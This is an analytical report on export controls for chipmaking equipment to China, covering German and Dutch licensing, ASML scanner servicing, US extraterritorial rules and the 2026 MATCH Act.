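The first reported request concerned chemicals. On 27 April 2023, Bloomberg reported that the German government was discussing limits on exports of chip chemicals to China. The same day, Reuters reported that the government had played the story down. BASF and Merck of Darmstadt were the two German companies most likely to be affected. Merck sells gases and polishing materials to fabs, and its customers include SMIC and the memory maker YMTC.

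A chemical industry expert objected at the time that most of the two companies' production for chipmakers took place outside Germany and even outside Europe. The company data that Germann and colleagues collected support this for Merck. It has four specialty gas plants, two in the United States and two in South Korea, and holds 64% of its long-term assets in the United States and only 12% in Germany. A German export control would not have covered much of this trade, while American rules already apply to Merck's American subsidiaries. The German list of July 2024 contains no chipmaking chemicals.

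The second request was about Zeiss. In March 2024, Bloomberg reported that the Biden administration was urging Germany, Japan and the Netherlands to restrict exports of chipmaking parts and materials to China, after Huawei and SMIC had made more advanced chips with older equipment. WinFuture's *USA fordern Lieferstopp auf Zeiss-Linsen für Chinas Chipfertiger*, a German summary of the Bloomberg report, puts Zeiss at the top of the list of companies the US wanted Germany to restrain. The US wanted to stop SMIC and others from getting spare parts for ASML scanners they already owned.

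According to WinFuture, Zeiss ships some products directly to Chinese customers, who fit them into existing machines. The article gives no quantities and names no customers. The claim is hard to reconcile with Zeiss's exclusive arrangement with ASML, unless Zeiss sends the parts on ASML's behalf or the article refers to other Zeiss products. Without figures, outsiders cannot tell whether a German ban would cut off an important supply or a minor one.

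The German government had hardly discussed the request at that point, and Scholz had reportedly not formed an opinion. He was due to travel to China in April, and Habeck was about to meet the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, in the United States. The US government hoped for a common position by the G7 summit in June.

Scholz and Habeck signed their ordinance a month after that summit. It covers some items that matter for advanced chips, but no scanner parts. On the public record, Germany did not do what the Americans had asked. Officials may have spoken to Zeiss privately or held up individual licences, neither of which would appear in a law gazette.

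### Slower licences under unchanged rules

Trumpf's chief executive, Nicola Leibinger-Kammüller, had already criticised Habeck's ministry in 2023 for handling applications to export laser systems to China so slowly that orders worth €85 million had piled up. She said that "capacity problems" were no answer from a ministry whose main task was to support German companies. WinFuture's *High-End-Laser* relays her remarks from the business newspaper Handelsblatt.

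The German government conceded that the work was slow and blamed unfilled posts. WinFuture adds that the ministry was also examining high-tech exports to China more thoroughly, and that customs officers were consulting BAFA on shipments. The article does not say that these lasers were for chipmaking. The backlog did not seriously threaten Trumpf, which had just raised its American sales from €650 million to €900 million.

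In November 2023 SÜSS MicroTec, a much smaller toolmaker near Munich, also reported that late licences had delayed its deliveries to China, although the legal basis had "not fundamentally changed in recent months". The company makes mask aligners, simple lithography machines that bring the mask into contact with the wafer and are less precise than scanners.

Germann and colleagues suspect that American pressure was behind the delays at SÜSS, but offer no direct evidence. This is possible, since the two governments were talking in 2023, but staff shortages and a more cautious ministry would explain the delays just as well. Either way, the German government slowed sales to China without adding anything to a control list, and companies could not tell from the published rules how long they would have to wait.

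### How German companies responded

*A Chip War Made in Germany?*, the 2024 study by Germann and colleagues, asks whether German companies follow American controls voluntarily. It starts from an American survey of the chip supply chain, which identified products that Chinese companies could barely make themselves. Eleven German companies supply such products:

- Siemens, for chip-design software
- Merck and Siltronic, for materials and wafers
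- SÜSS MicroTec, Heidelberg Instruments, Raith, Vistec, PVA TePla, Focus, Bruker and Zeiss, for manufacturing or inspection tools

Trumpf is not among them, even though no EUV scanner works without its laser.

The study then examines three of the eleven. It uses commercial databases, annual reports and press articles to measure how much each depends on the United States and how it reacted to American controls.

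| | Merck | Siemens | SÜSS MicroTec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main chip products | Gases and other materials | Design software | Mask aligners and mask cleaners |
| Share of assets in the US | 64% of long-term assets | 43% of long-term assets | 15% of invested capital |
| China's share of revenue | 13% | 12% | About a third |
| Response to American controls | Invested in a new Chinese site and planned to buy fewer American raw materials | Kept two Chinese distributors until the US blacklisted them | Looked for replacements for American suppliers and expanded in Taiwan |

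Siemens is the clearest case of slow compliance. In 2022, the Washington Post reported that two Chinese distributors had resold Siemens engineering software to universities with military ties. Siemens replied that it had not known about the distributors' military links and that neither the United States nor the EU had restricted the software. It stopped doing business with them only after June 2023, when the United States added them to its Entity List. Companies need a licence to supply American products to the foreign organisations on that list. American officials said that one distributor's military work included hypersonic weapons.

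The evidence on the other two is weaker. Merck had commercial reasons to produce close to its Chinese customers, and SÜSS said it was expanding in Taiwan to meet demand from the boom in artificial intelligence. According to the study, the Taiwanese plant also frees SÜSS from German licensing delays. This is true but does not show that SÜSS expanded there to avoid them. The study also contrasts SÜSS with Canon, whose chief executive said he did not expect to be able to sell its nanoimprint machines, which stamp patterns onto wafers, to China. SÜSS is developing similar machines and had made no such statement, but its silence is little evidence of its plans.

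The claim that all three depend heavily on American technology also fits SÜSS least well. The company closed its Californian factory in 2020 and buys only 6% of its supplies in North America. It still uses technology from American companies it has bought and puts American components in its machines, which may be enough to bring some of its products under American rules.

### Do car exports explain German reluctance?

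Germann and colleagues argue that sales to China cannot explain why German companies were slower to comply than Japanese or South Korean ones. In 2022, Germany sent 25.8% of its chipmaking equipment exports to China, worth $926 million. The shares for Japan (28.7%) and South Korea (51.3%) were higher. The Netherlands sent only 14.7%, but this was worth $2.45 billion.

They attribute this to the car industry. Merck, Siemens and SÜSS all supply Infineon, the leading maker of chips for cars. Infineon earned 51% of its revenue from its automotive business and 32% of its revenue in China, compared with 12% each in Germany and the United States. Its customers include large car suppliers such as Bosch and ZF, which supply carmakers that sell heavily in China. Chinese laws allow the government to restrict companies that support foreign sanctions, or even seize their assets. If a German toolmaker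 voluntarily stopped selling to China, China might therefore retaliate against the toolmaker's most important customers in Germany.

The supply links are well documented, but the study does not show that managers at the three companies had carmakers in mind. It also uses group-wide revenue figures. Siemens makes trains and factory equipment, and Merck makes medicines, so their chip businesses could depend much more on China than 12% or 13% suggests. SÜSS earned about a third of its revenue in China, which alone gave it enough reason to keep selling there.

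Carmakers' exposure to China cannot by itself explain the difference between Germany and Japan. Japan's carmakers also have large businesses in China, yet its government adopted controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023. Japan depends on American military protection in a region where China is the main threat, and this dependence may have outweighed its carmakers' interests.

Chinese law suggests a simpler reason for slow compliance. The Stuttgart chamber of commerce advises companies to show that American authorities are forcing them to act. A company can tell Beijing that it had no choice if it waits for a direct order, but not if it withdraws early. This would give Siemens a reason to wait even if Germany had no car industry.

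The car-industry explanation probably fits the German government better, since it has to weigh toolmaking exports to China, worth less than $1 billion in 2022, against the country's largest industry. It does not fit Zeiss's chip division well, because the division's exposure to China comes mainly through ASML's sales. Zeiss is not one of the study's three case studies, which were chosen from listed companies with enough public data.

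The figures are from 2022 and 2023, and the trade has changed since. In the third quarter of 2026, ASML sold about €1.9 billion of systems to China, nearly as much as the Dutch total for all of 2022. Zeiss's indirect exposure has presumably grown with ASML's sales. If cars are the main reason for German caution, the companies should become more willing to follow American controls as German carmakers lose business in China. The study's data end too early to test this.

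### The Merz government and the MATCH Act

Friedrich Merz became chancellor on 6 May 2025. Later that month, Germany and the other EU member states confirmed the commitments that put precise immersion scanners on the EU list, and in April 2026 Germany accepted further commitments. Officials must have prepared the first step under Scholz, but the Merz government has twice accepted wider controls when the EU adopted them jointly. These commitments are to European partners, and Germany still decides on each licence itself.

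The German government's position on the MATCH Act is much harder to establish. The bill would ban exports of immersion scanners to all of China and bar sales, spare parts and servicing for five named companies, including SMIC and Huawei. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes the Netherlands and Japan as the main allies Washington would have to negotiate with. Germany would still be affected, because Zeiss would sell fewer lenses if ASML sold fewer scanners. Parts sent from Germany to the five companies would also be an obvious target for the restrictions.

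In November 2026, POLITICO reported on the Dutch campaign against the bill. UA.News' *Netherlands rejects US attempt to restrict ASML sales to China* summarises the report and mentions that people in Germany have also voiced concerns, but does not say who. Freedom Bunker's *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026), a reposted article, says that Germany "has also raised objections", also without naming a minister or official. This wording makes the objections sound like government policy, which the UA.News summary does not support.

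IO+ names two members of the European Parliament: Bart Groothuis, who is Dutch, and Bernd Lange, a German Social Democrat. Neither speaks for his national government. Groothuis complained that Washington wants to block European machines while letting some American companies sell AI chips to China.

European leaders criticised the bill again at a technology meeting in Paris in early December. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, rejected unilateral measures, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, called the American approach coercion. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on controls rather than impose them on each other. UA.News' *EU criticizes US bill on control of European chip exports*, which relays the German broadcaster Tagesschau, cites no German politician. Šefčovič speaks for the EU on trade, but export licences are a national matter, so his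 remarks do not show what the German government would do.

These reports also contain no comment from BAFA, Zeiss, Trumpf or a German industry association. The companies have obvious commercial reasons to oppose the bill, but that doesn't mean they have publicly opposed it. Trumpf's complaints in 2023 were about slow German licensing, not American law. The German government may be lobbying quietly, or it may be content to let the Dutch lead because ASML has the most to lose.

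Congress had not passed the bill by the Paris meeting but could still do so in December. European governments, including Germany's, have a chance to raise the bill with President Trump in person at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

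## Servicing, spare parts and upgrades for machines already in China

More than 300 ASML machines operate in China, according to IO+. A ban on new sales would leave them running, so American officials also want to cut off the parts, software and labour that keep them working. The United States already bars its own toolmakers from servicing equipment in China's advanced fabs, but Dutch companies are largely allowed to do so, although they need a licence for much of what they send.

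### What keeps a scanner running

The light in an immersion scanner comes from an excimer laser, which sends electrical discharges through a gas mixture containing argon and fluorine. The gas weakens with use and the discharges wear down the electrodes, so engineers have to renew the gas regularly and eventually replace the electrodes. They also have to keep bubbles and particles out of the water under the lens, because these print as defects. The chucks that hold the wafers wear too, and a chuck that is no longer perfectly flat can blur or shift the pattern.

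Even when nothing breaks, the scanner slowly drifts out of adjustment. Engineers expose test wafers, measure where the patterns landed and correct the settings. Software updates fix bugs and keep the scanner compatible with the measuring tools around it. ChinaTalk describes this as constant work by full-time staff stationed at the fab. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, confirmed in July 2024 that the company still had employees in its Chinese customers' fabs, according to the research firm TrendForce.

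Without servicing, a fab first loses output because its machines are stopped more of the time. A scanner that runs 80% of the time instead of 90% exposes about 11% fewer wafers, and a fab that needs several exposures for one layer has little scanner time to spare.

Drift lowers the yield as well. If a scanner's overlay error grows from 2.4 to 3.5 nm, the typical error between two masks grows from about 3.4 nm to about 5 nm. An error of 5 nm is a quarter of the gap between the tightest wires on a 7 nm-class chip. The fab could move the scanner to coarser layers, where the same error does little harm. Poor maintenance therefore affects advanced chips first, and a worn scanner can keep making less advanced ones for longer.

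### How quickly would the machines fail?

IO+ says that yields in Chinese fabs would degrade within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance, but gives no source. ChinaTalk says unnamed experts think all the tools would be inoperable within a year. Neither publication provides failure rates or maintenance records, so to an outsider both figures look like guesses.

The one-year figure looks too short for a whole fleet. With random failures, 95% of the scanners would stop within a year only if each had a more than 50% chance of breaking down beyond local repair every quarter. Parts that wear out on a schedule could stop many machines at about the same time, but a fab can stock those parts in advance. It can also take parts from one broken scanner to repair several others.

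The experience with American tools suggests that fabs find ways to keep machines running after the manufacturer leaves. American toolmakers lost access to China's advanced fabs in October 2022, but ten months later Huawei's phones contained a 7 nm-class processor made by SMIC, and ChinaTalk still describes Chinese fabs as producing advanced chips in 2026. The comparison with ASML's scanners is imperfect, because Chinese toolmakers are much closer to replacing American etching and deposition machines.

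ChinaTalk explains how Chinese fabs might service their scanners without ASML. ASML and Tokyo Electron recruit most of their field engineers in China, and the industry often uses local subcontractors. If ASML withdrew, Chinese fabs could hire the same people at higher pay, but they would still lack the specialists whom ASML sends from abroad for some jobs.

Parts would be harder to replace. ASML's subsidiary Cymer and Gigaphoton of Japan supply the lasers, and it is unclear whether a ban would stop them from delivering directly to a fab. Beijing RSLaser could offer a substitute laser, and unauthorised suppliers sell copies of other parts, sometimes made from leaked designs. Nobody outside ASML and its customers knows how well such parts would maintain a scanner's overlay accuracy. Zeiss's lens modules have no obvious substitute, though they probably need replacing far less often than a laser.

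### Which parts and services need a Dutch licence

The American servicing rule depends mainly on the customer, so it blocks a job in an advanced Chinese fab even if the job needs only a common part. Dutch law starts with what the company sends, which produces a more complicated result:

| What ASML provides | For the NXT:2000i and later | For the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | For dry scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
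| Specially designed spare part | Licence probably needed | Licence needed | No licence |
| Standard pump, valve or cable | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Software specially designed for using the scanner | Licence needed | Licence needed | No licence |
| Technical documents for repairs | Apparently no licence | Licence needed for some | No licence |
| Add-on that raises output by 1% or more | Licence needed | Licence needed | No licence |
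| Engineer's labour alone | Licence only in special cases | Licence only in special cases | No licence |

An item marked "no licence" may still need one under another entry or the catch-all. Labour needs a licence in the special cases listed in Article 8 of the EU Regulation, such as when the authorities inform ASML that the scanner may serve a military end use.

The rows on software and documents depend on the word "use", which EU law defines as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. According to the Staatscourant, the Dutch list covers software for the use of the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, and technology "required" for that use. A diagnostic program can therefore need a licence even if ASML only lets an engineer in Shanghai download it. For the newer models, the technology entry moved to the EU list in November 2025. The EU entry covers only technology for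 development and production so, read literally, the rules are now looser on repair manuals for the newer models than for the older two.

General notes to the EU list, which also apply to the Dutch one, exempt from control the minimum software and technology needed to maintain or repair a machine whose export the authorities have approved. Many scanners in China left the Netherlands before ASML needed a licence to export them, so it is unclear whether the exemption applies to them. The exemption does not cover spare parts for any machine.

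The minister decides on these applications one at a time, as with complete scanners, and has published no separate policy for servicing. In *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen*, a written exchange with parliament in May 2026 that discusses the American plans, the trade minister calls national security considerations decisive in export control (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, 2026). The government controls repairs most strongly through licences for parts. It can approve a laser component for a fab that makes car chips and refuse the same component to SMIC's advanced lines. It has much less power over an engineer who arrives with no listed part, program or document.

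American law already limits some of ASML's repairs. In 2024 Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, told Reuters that for a limited number of systems in China "we can service them, but not with U.S. content". He said ASML could install and service everything else it had sold. Tom's Hardware relays both remarks in *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*.

### Why an upgrade differs from a repair

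Since April 2025, entry 3B801.f.7 of the Dutch list has covered equipment designed or modified to make a listed immersion scanner process at least 1% more wafers per hour. For a scanner that exposes 250 wafers an hour, that is 2.5 more. The entry applies to add-ons for scanners in both overlay bands.

An upgrade adds capacity, much as a new machine would, while a repair only restores capacity that the fab already had. If a Chinese company owned 100 immersion scanners and made each 10% faster, it would gain the output of ten more scanners without importing any. This would help a fab without EUV more than most, because multiple patterning uses so much scanner time. The government's explanatory notes of November 2025 give no reason for the entry, but the added capacity is probably the main one.

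Upgrades are also a substantial business. In the second quarter of 2026, ASML earned €2.8 billion worldwide from servicing and upgrading installed machines (ASML, 2026). This was €300 million more than it had expected, because customers wanted higher productivity.

The list already covers components specially designed for the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, so the throughput entry probably exists to catch add-ons that an exporter could describe as general-purpose equipment, or that another company makes. Under this entry, an exporter only has to ask what the add-on was designed to achieve.

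The distinction between repairs and upgrades is less clear in a working fab. Suppliers often replace an old part with an improved version, and a part that breaks down less often will raise the average number of wafers per hour over a month. Because the entry covers an increase "over any time interval", such a part might need a licence as an upgrade. The text also leaves unclear whether the baseline is the scanner's performance when new or just before the repair. Using its performance just before the repair would make almost every successful repair an upgrade, which the government is very unlikely to have intended.

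The entry covering throughput add-ons is only on the Dutch national list, so a German company does not automatically need a licence to send one to China.

### The dispute since April 2024

The American government asked the Netherlands in April 2024 to stop ASML from servicing some equipment in China. Lim (2024), in *The U.S. reportedly wants the Netherlands to stop fixing advanced chipmaking tools*, reported the plan early that month. By June, the Dutch government had neither agreed nor ruled it out, and ASML's service contracts remained in force, according to Silicon UK's *US Urges Netherlands, Japan To Increase Chip Kit Restrictions For China*, which relays Reuters. Alan Estevez, the American official in charge of export policy, was then visiting The Hague and Tokyo to ask the allies to restrict supplies to more Chinese factories as well.

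In late August 2024, Bloomberg reported that Dutch Prime Minister Dick Schoof's cabinet would probably not renew certain licences for servicing and spare parts for ASML's best immersion scanners when the licences expired at the end of the year. SemiWiki's *Huawei, SMIC rely on ASML machines for advanced chipmaking* contains a copy of the article. Bits&Chips' *ASML faces more restrictions in China as Dutch government gives in* adds that Washington had reportedly threatened to act on its own to stop the servicing if the Netherlands and Japan did not.

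About a week later, the Dutch government took over licensing of the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, including their spare parts. It is not publicly known what happened to the licences due to expire in December. ChinaTalk reported in 2026 that ASML was still servicing advanced scanners in Chinese fabs, so the government apparently did not stop the work altogether, though it may have refused some customers or parts. When the United States issued its next package of controls in December 2024, ASML warned that exports of its DUV scanners to certain sites could be affected if the Dutch government made a similar security assessment, according to NL Times' *ASML expects limited impact of U.S. chip export restrictions*.

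In April 2026, the MATCH Act proposed making the American request a legal obligation. Eight days after the bill was introduced in the House, Hoogeveen, an MP for the right-wing party JA21, asked whether a servicing ban would amount to a forced breach of contract. Sjoerdsma replied on 12 May that companies might need a licence to maintain machines they had already delivered, and that officials would normally refuse it. The effect would depend on the detailed rules and any exceptions. He grouped the question about contracts with two others and did not answer it.

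MPs asked again how real the risk was that customers would sue ASML or its Dutch suppliers. In his reply of 15 June, Sjoerdsma largely repeated the earlier text and again left the question open. He also declined to speculate about Chinese retaliation, but described a Chinese decree that allows countermeasures against foreign laws that have effects outside the countries that passed them. China has announced a list of foreign organisations that help to carry out such laws.

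It would therefore matter to ASML which government ordered it to stop. If the Dutch minister refused a licence for spare parts, ASML could cite Dutch law. If it obeyed an American order that the Dutch government publicly opposed, a Chinese customer could more easily argue that ASML had chosen to break its contract. The contracts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how they deal with either case.

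Sjoerdsma then took his objections to Washington. On 23 June he met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and members of Congress, and called it "exceptional" to raise Dutch concerns with Congress in this way, according to The Star's *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs* (2026). In early December the dispute over servicing was still open, and Congress had not yet voted on the bill.

### What a servicing ban would cost ASML

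IO+ reported in November 2026 that ASML's CFO, Roger Dassen, had warned that a full servicing ban would cut revenue by 14% to 15% and operating income by 16% to 17%. These numbers do not fit ASML's accounts. The company's revenue in 2025 was €32.7 billion, so the loss would be €4.6 billion to €4.9 billion. *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* puts worldwide sales of services and upgrades at €8.2 billion. More than half of that would have to come from China, which accounted for only a third of ASML's total revenue.

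*What is MATCH Act and what it means for ASML?*, from the financial news site AllMind, attributes the same percentages to Bank of America, as an estimate for a ban on both servicing and sales of immersion scanners. That account is much more plausible. IO+ does not say when or where Dassen gave his warning, and it probably misattributed the bank's figures to him and applied them to the wrong measure.

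In its annual report, ASML warns in general terms that changes in export controls "may have a material impact" on its business. In 2024 it played down the effect of a servicing ban, according to Tom's Hardware.

Other estimates also suggest that servicing is the smaller part of the loss. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gives $1 billion to $1.5 billion as the usual figure for the service revenue at stake, or about 3% to 4% of ASML's 2025 sales. JPMorgan's analysts expect the MATCH Act as a whole to reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by about 10%, according to Nieuws.nl's *Analisten* (2026). Pascoe's *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%* (2026) reports that in the analysts' worst case, ASML would lose up to half of its revenue from servicing immersion scanners.

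ChinaTalk claims that allied companies earn as much as 25% of their income from servicing tools in China. That cannot be true of ASML, which earns about 25% of its revenue from servicing and upgrades in all countries combined.

### Would a ban achieve more than continued service?

A ban on new scanners limits how fast Chinese fabs can grow but does not reduce their current output. A servicing ban would begin to affect existing machines immediately. For this reason, Kotasthane (2026), in *ASML's Blowout Quarter Is a Geopolitical Signal*, considers it the more important of the two measures. Fairness is also an issue, because American toolmakers gave up this business in 2022 on the assumption that allied countries would follow.

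Dassen expects any benefit to be limited. In October 2026 he said that restrictions on immersion technology "might slow down China" but would not stop it from building its own equipment, according to The Vanguard USA's *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China*. ASML would lose money from the bill, which gives him a reason to oppose it. But ChinaTalk, which takes the American case seriously, also doubts that Chinese fabs would come to a halt. A slower decline could still be useful if the aim is to limit how many AI processors China makes over the next few years.

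One security argument for continued service is that ASML's staff can see which machines are running and how heavily the fab uses them, and may notice when a fab that claims to make ordinary chips changes its production. ASML would lose this information if its staff left. The argument is weakened by the lack of public evidence that ASML passes such observations to the Dutch government, and by how closely chipmakers guard their production secrets.

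Servicing also gives the Netherlands leverage over Chinese fabs. A fab that depends on Dutch parts has a reason to respect the conditions of its licences, and the Dutch government can threaten to stop deliveries in a later crisis. If the government carries out the threat, it loses that leverage and gives the fab every reason to buy Chinese parts. The leverage weakens even without a cutoff, because Chinese engineers are learning to make the parts and Chinese fabs have had since April 2024 to stockpile them.

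The Netherlands could take a narrower step under its existing powers by refusing specially designed parts to advanced fabs while still supplying other fabs. This would keep ASML's staff in most Chinese fabs and hinder the production that worries both governments. However, a company such as SMIC could order parts for one fab and install them in another. Many spare parts fit in a box, so they are easier to move unnoticed than a whole scanner.

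## How American law reaches European machines, and what the MATCH Act would add

Sending a scanner or a spare part to China can require an American licence as well as a Dutch one, even if ASML builds the machine in Veldhoven and ships it straight to Shanghai. BIS, the American export control agency, issues the American licence but has so far left the control of most Dutch and German exports to the two governments. The MATCH Act would require BIS to control those exports itself if the two governments do not adopt controls as strict as the American ones.

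### Parts, technology and people

Suppose SMIC orders an NXT:1980i for a fab that makes advanced chips. BIS has three legal routes to that sale.

Under the de minimis rule, a scanner needs an American licence if the American parts inside it exceed a certain share of its value, usually 25%, as in the EUV case of 2019. Only parts that would themselves need an American licence count towards that share. In a hypothetical €50 million scanner with €8 million of such parts, the share is 16%, so ASML does not need an American licence. If BIS lowers the threshold to zero, one controlled part is enough to require a licence, and the scanner's laser usually comes from Cymer in California.

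The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) depends on the technology behind the scanner, so it can apply to a machine with no American parts. BIS has written several versions for different products and buyers, but they all combine the same tests:

1. The scanner is the direct product of certain American software or technology, or comes from a plant whose essential equipment is.
2. It is a type of equipment that the rule covers.
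3. It is going to a country, company or use that the rule covers.

A chipmaking machine can also pass the first test if it contains a chip made with American technology. Fabs everywhere use American tools, so almost any machine with electronics passes.

BIS can also restrict people. Since October 2022, American citizens, permanent residents and companies have needed a licence to support the production of advanced chips in China, even if nothing they supply is American. ASML told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers. A year later, BIS exempted individuals who work for companies based in close partner countries, including the Netherlands and Germany. An American engineer at ASML can therefore help install the scanner at SMIC. The exemption does not cover companies, so Cymer would still need a licence to service the laser there.

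American spare parts remain subject to American export controls wherever they are stored, so BIS can stop ASML from shipping one from a Dutch warehouse to an advanced Chinese fab. This is why ASML said in 2024 that it could service some systems in China only without American content.

### The rules of October 2023 and December 2024

In October 2023, BIS cut the de minimis threshold to zero for immersion scanners in the NXT:1980i's overlay band if the buyer would use them to make advanced logic chips. Such sales to SMIC then needed an American license until September 2024, when the Dutch government added these scanners to its own control list, which met the rule's condition for an exemption.

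The package of 2 December 2024 extended the FDPR to chipmaking equipment in general. One new rule covers listed tools bound for China and other countries under an American arms embargo. Another covers a wider range of tools bound for Chinese fabs and companies that BIS marks with a footnote on its Entity List. BIS also set the de minimis threshold at zero for these exports. On their own, the two rules would have put much of the equipment on the Dutch list under American licensing as well.

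They come with a large exemption, however. Shipments that start in any of the more than 30 countries listed in Supplement No. 4 to Part 742 of the American export regulations, including the Netherlands, Germany and Japan, do not need these licences. ASML is exempt when it ships an inspection machine to China from the Netherlands, but not from Taiwan or South Korea, which are not listed. Germany was listed although its own controls covered only a few of the tools, so matching controls were evidently not required. BIS can remove a country by amending the regulation.

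ChinaTalk describes a pattern in which the United States tightens its own controls first and gives the Dutch and Japanese governments time to follow. Many in Congress think the two allies have had enough time. BIS has not substantively updated the U.S. controls since December 2024, and the Trump administration has considered loosening some of them.

### What the bill would restrict

Republican congressman Michael Baumgartner introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) on 2 April. Republican senator Pete Ricketts introduced the U.S. Senate's version, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), on 13 April.

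Both bills would stop sales of a chipmaking tool to the whole of China if neither China nor another hostile country makes a comparable one in sufficient numbers. Under the Senate bill, a Chinese tool would count as comparable only if advanced chipmakers outside these countries were at least as willing to buy it as the market leader's, taking into account its cost, speed and reliability. Production would have to meet 75% of the hostile countries' demand.

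Officials would apply this test to most tools, but both bills name immersion scanners on the list. The House bill adds "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics", which would make the 2.40 nm limit irrelevant for China. An exception would let foreign companies keep supplying the fabs they already own there. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank that supports the bill, presents this exception as a way for American and allied chipmakers to keep operating in China.

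Stricter rules apply to covered facilities, which include Chinese-owned fabs that make advanced chips and every site of SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei and Hua Hong, even those that make only simple chips. They also include Chinese toolmakers, and the affiliates and joint-venture partners of all these companies. The ban for these sites covers anything BIS could bring under American law, such as a product with any American content or with a chip presumably made using American technology. ASML could still sell a dry scanner to most other Chinese chipmakers but not to SMIC, although neither sale needs a Dutch licence today.

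Both bills define servicing to include installation, calibration, repairs, software updates, training and advice, whether in person or remote. Allies would have to require a licence for such work at covered facilities and refuse to grant one. Dutch law, by contrast, seldom requires a licence for an engineer's labour.

The bills' definition of countrywide controls includes servicing. Read literally, it would stop ASML from repairing an immersion scanner in any Chinese-owned fab, including one that makes chips for washing machines. ChinaTalk's summary of the bills is narrower and mentions only covered facilities.

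### The deadlines and what follows

The periods run from the day the bill becomes law:

1. Officials at the Commerce and State Departments start talks with the allies immediately. Within 60 days, they identify the equipment and the facilities.
2. Within 150 days, Commerce applies the controls to American companies. By the same date, officials tell Congress whether the allies have matched them.
3. Officials may extend the allies' deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps" to comply.
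4. If an ally still falls short, Commerce has to impose the controls on exports from that country itself.

If the bill became law on 31 December 2026, the deadlines would be 1 March, 30 May and, with the full extension, 28 August 2027.

Commerce could carry out the fourth step in two ways. It could claim authority over the whole scanner, through the FDPR or a zero de minimis threshold. Or it could restrict an essential American component, for example by forbidding Cymer to supply lasers for scanners bound for China. It would also have to ban exports to covered facilities and control servicing there. Commerce could lift the controls once the ally adopted equivalent ones, but would have to restore them within 60 days of a finding that the ally had materially weakened its own.

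For the NXT:1980i, the rules would change as follows:

| Period | Buyer: SMIC fab making advanced chips | Buyer: Chinese-owned fab making only simple chips |
|---|---|---|
| Before the October 2023 rule | No licence | No licence |
| Until September 2024 | American licence | No licence |
| Since September 2024 | Dutch licence, decided case by case | Dutch licence, decided case by case |
| Under the MATCH Act, after the deadline | Banned | Normally refused |

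The second column assumes that the company is not one of the five named in the bill or connected to one of them.

### How the House committee changed the bill

Baumgartner rewrote the bill before the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted on it. His new text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), gives allies more time and is less strict in several other ways.

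| | Original House bill | Senate bill | House committee version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify items | 60 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| Time for allies to match | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days |
| Immersion scanners | All, by name | All, by name | Apparently all, by control code |
| Cryogenic etching tools | Named | Named | Not named |
| Countrywide export licences | Refused | Refused | Presumption of denial |
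| Servicing at covered facilities | Licence refused | Licence refused | Licence required |
| Huawei and Hua Hong | Named | Named | Not named |
| Expiry | After five years | None | After five years |

Cryogenic etching tools chill the wafer well below freezing while they etch, which helps them cut very deep, narrow holes for memory chips. Dropping them from the bill matters more to American and Japanese toolmakers than to Dutch ones. Officials could still add them after their review if China cannot make comparable tools.

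The committee version no longer mentions immersion scanners by name either, but it would probably still cover all of them. It refers to an American control code for less precise scanners and excludes one of the code's conditions, apparently the one on overlay. Huawei's advanced fabs remain covered because of what they make, while a Hua Hong site that makes only simple chips would probably escape the stricter rules.

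Unless officials decide otherwise, the Senate bill also covers everything under the American code 3B993, which includes counterparts to several tools on the Dutch national list. The committee version automatically covers only the scanners under this code, so the Senate bill could cost ASML and ASM International considerably more.

The change to servicing is harder to assess. The committee version requires a licence but does not tell officials to refuse it. However, a later clause requires them to certify that applications for servicing licences "are reviewed under the same standard". This could mean that American and allied officials must treat applications alike, or that they must apply the presumption of denial in the preceding clause. If it means the latter, the change would achieve little.

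The versions also differ on how much discretion officials have. Under the Senate bill, officials judge each ally separately and, before Commerce acts against a country, must certify that diplomacy has failed and that further delay would materially harm American security. The bill does not specify what happens if an ally has not complied but officials cannot honestly certify both points. An administration might use that gap to avoid a quarrel with The Hague. The House versions give officials less discretion, because Commerce must act unless they certify that all allies have complied.

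The committee version also provides that nothing in the Act directs officials to enact "unilateral controls" where an ally's controls do not have the same practical effect. This provision seems intended to protect American toolmakers from new restrictions that their foreign competitors escape. But it fits poorly with the Act's requirement that Commerce tighten controls on American companies by the same day that allies have to comply. If the allies had not complied by then, an American toolmaker could cite the provision against the tighter controls.

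### From committee to the defence bill

The committee approved the bill on 22 April by 36 votes to 8. AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026) lists 19 Republican and 9 Democratic cosponsors in the House. The Senate bill also has bipartisan support, including from Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader.

Few bills pass Congress on their own, so the sponsors tried to attach this one to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. In June, Baumgartner proposed doing so through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which kept the 240-day deadline and added two concessions. Officials would consult allies when choosing the equipment and facilities, and could keep the certifications and reports to Congress confidential. An ally could then promise controls without announcing a deal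 with Washington, much as the Dutch and Japanese governments did in 2023.

*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article republished by Sen. Banks's office, reported in mid-July that the Senate's defence bill would probably include the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips. The Senate text, Amendment 6585, kept the shorter deadline of 150 days plus up to 90 more, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a newsletter article by Amuse on X that opposes the act.

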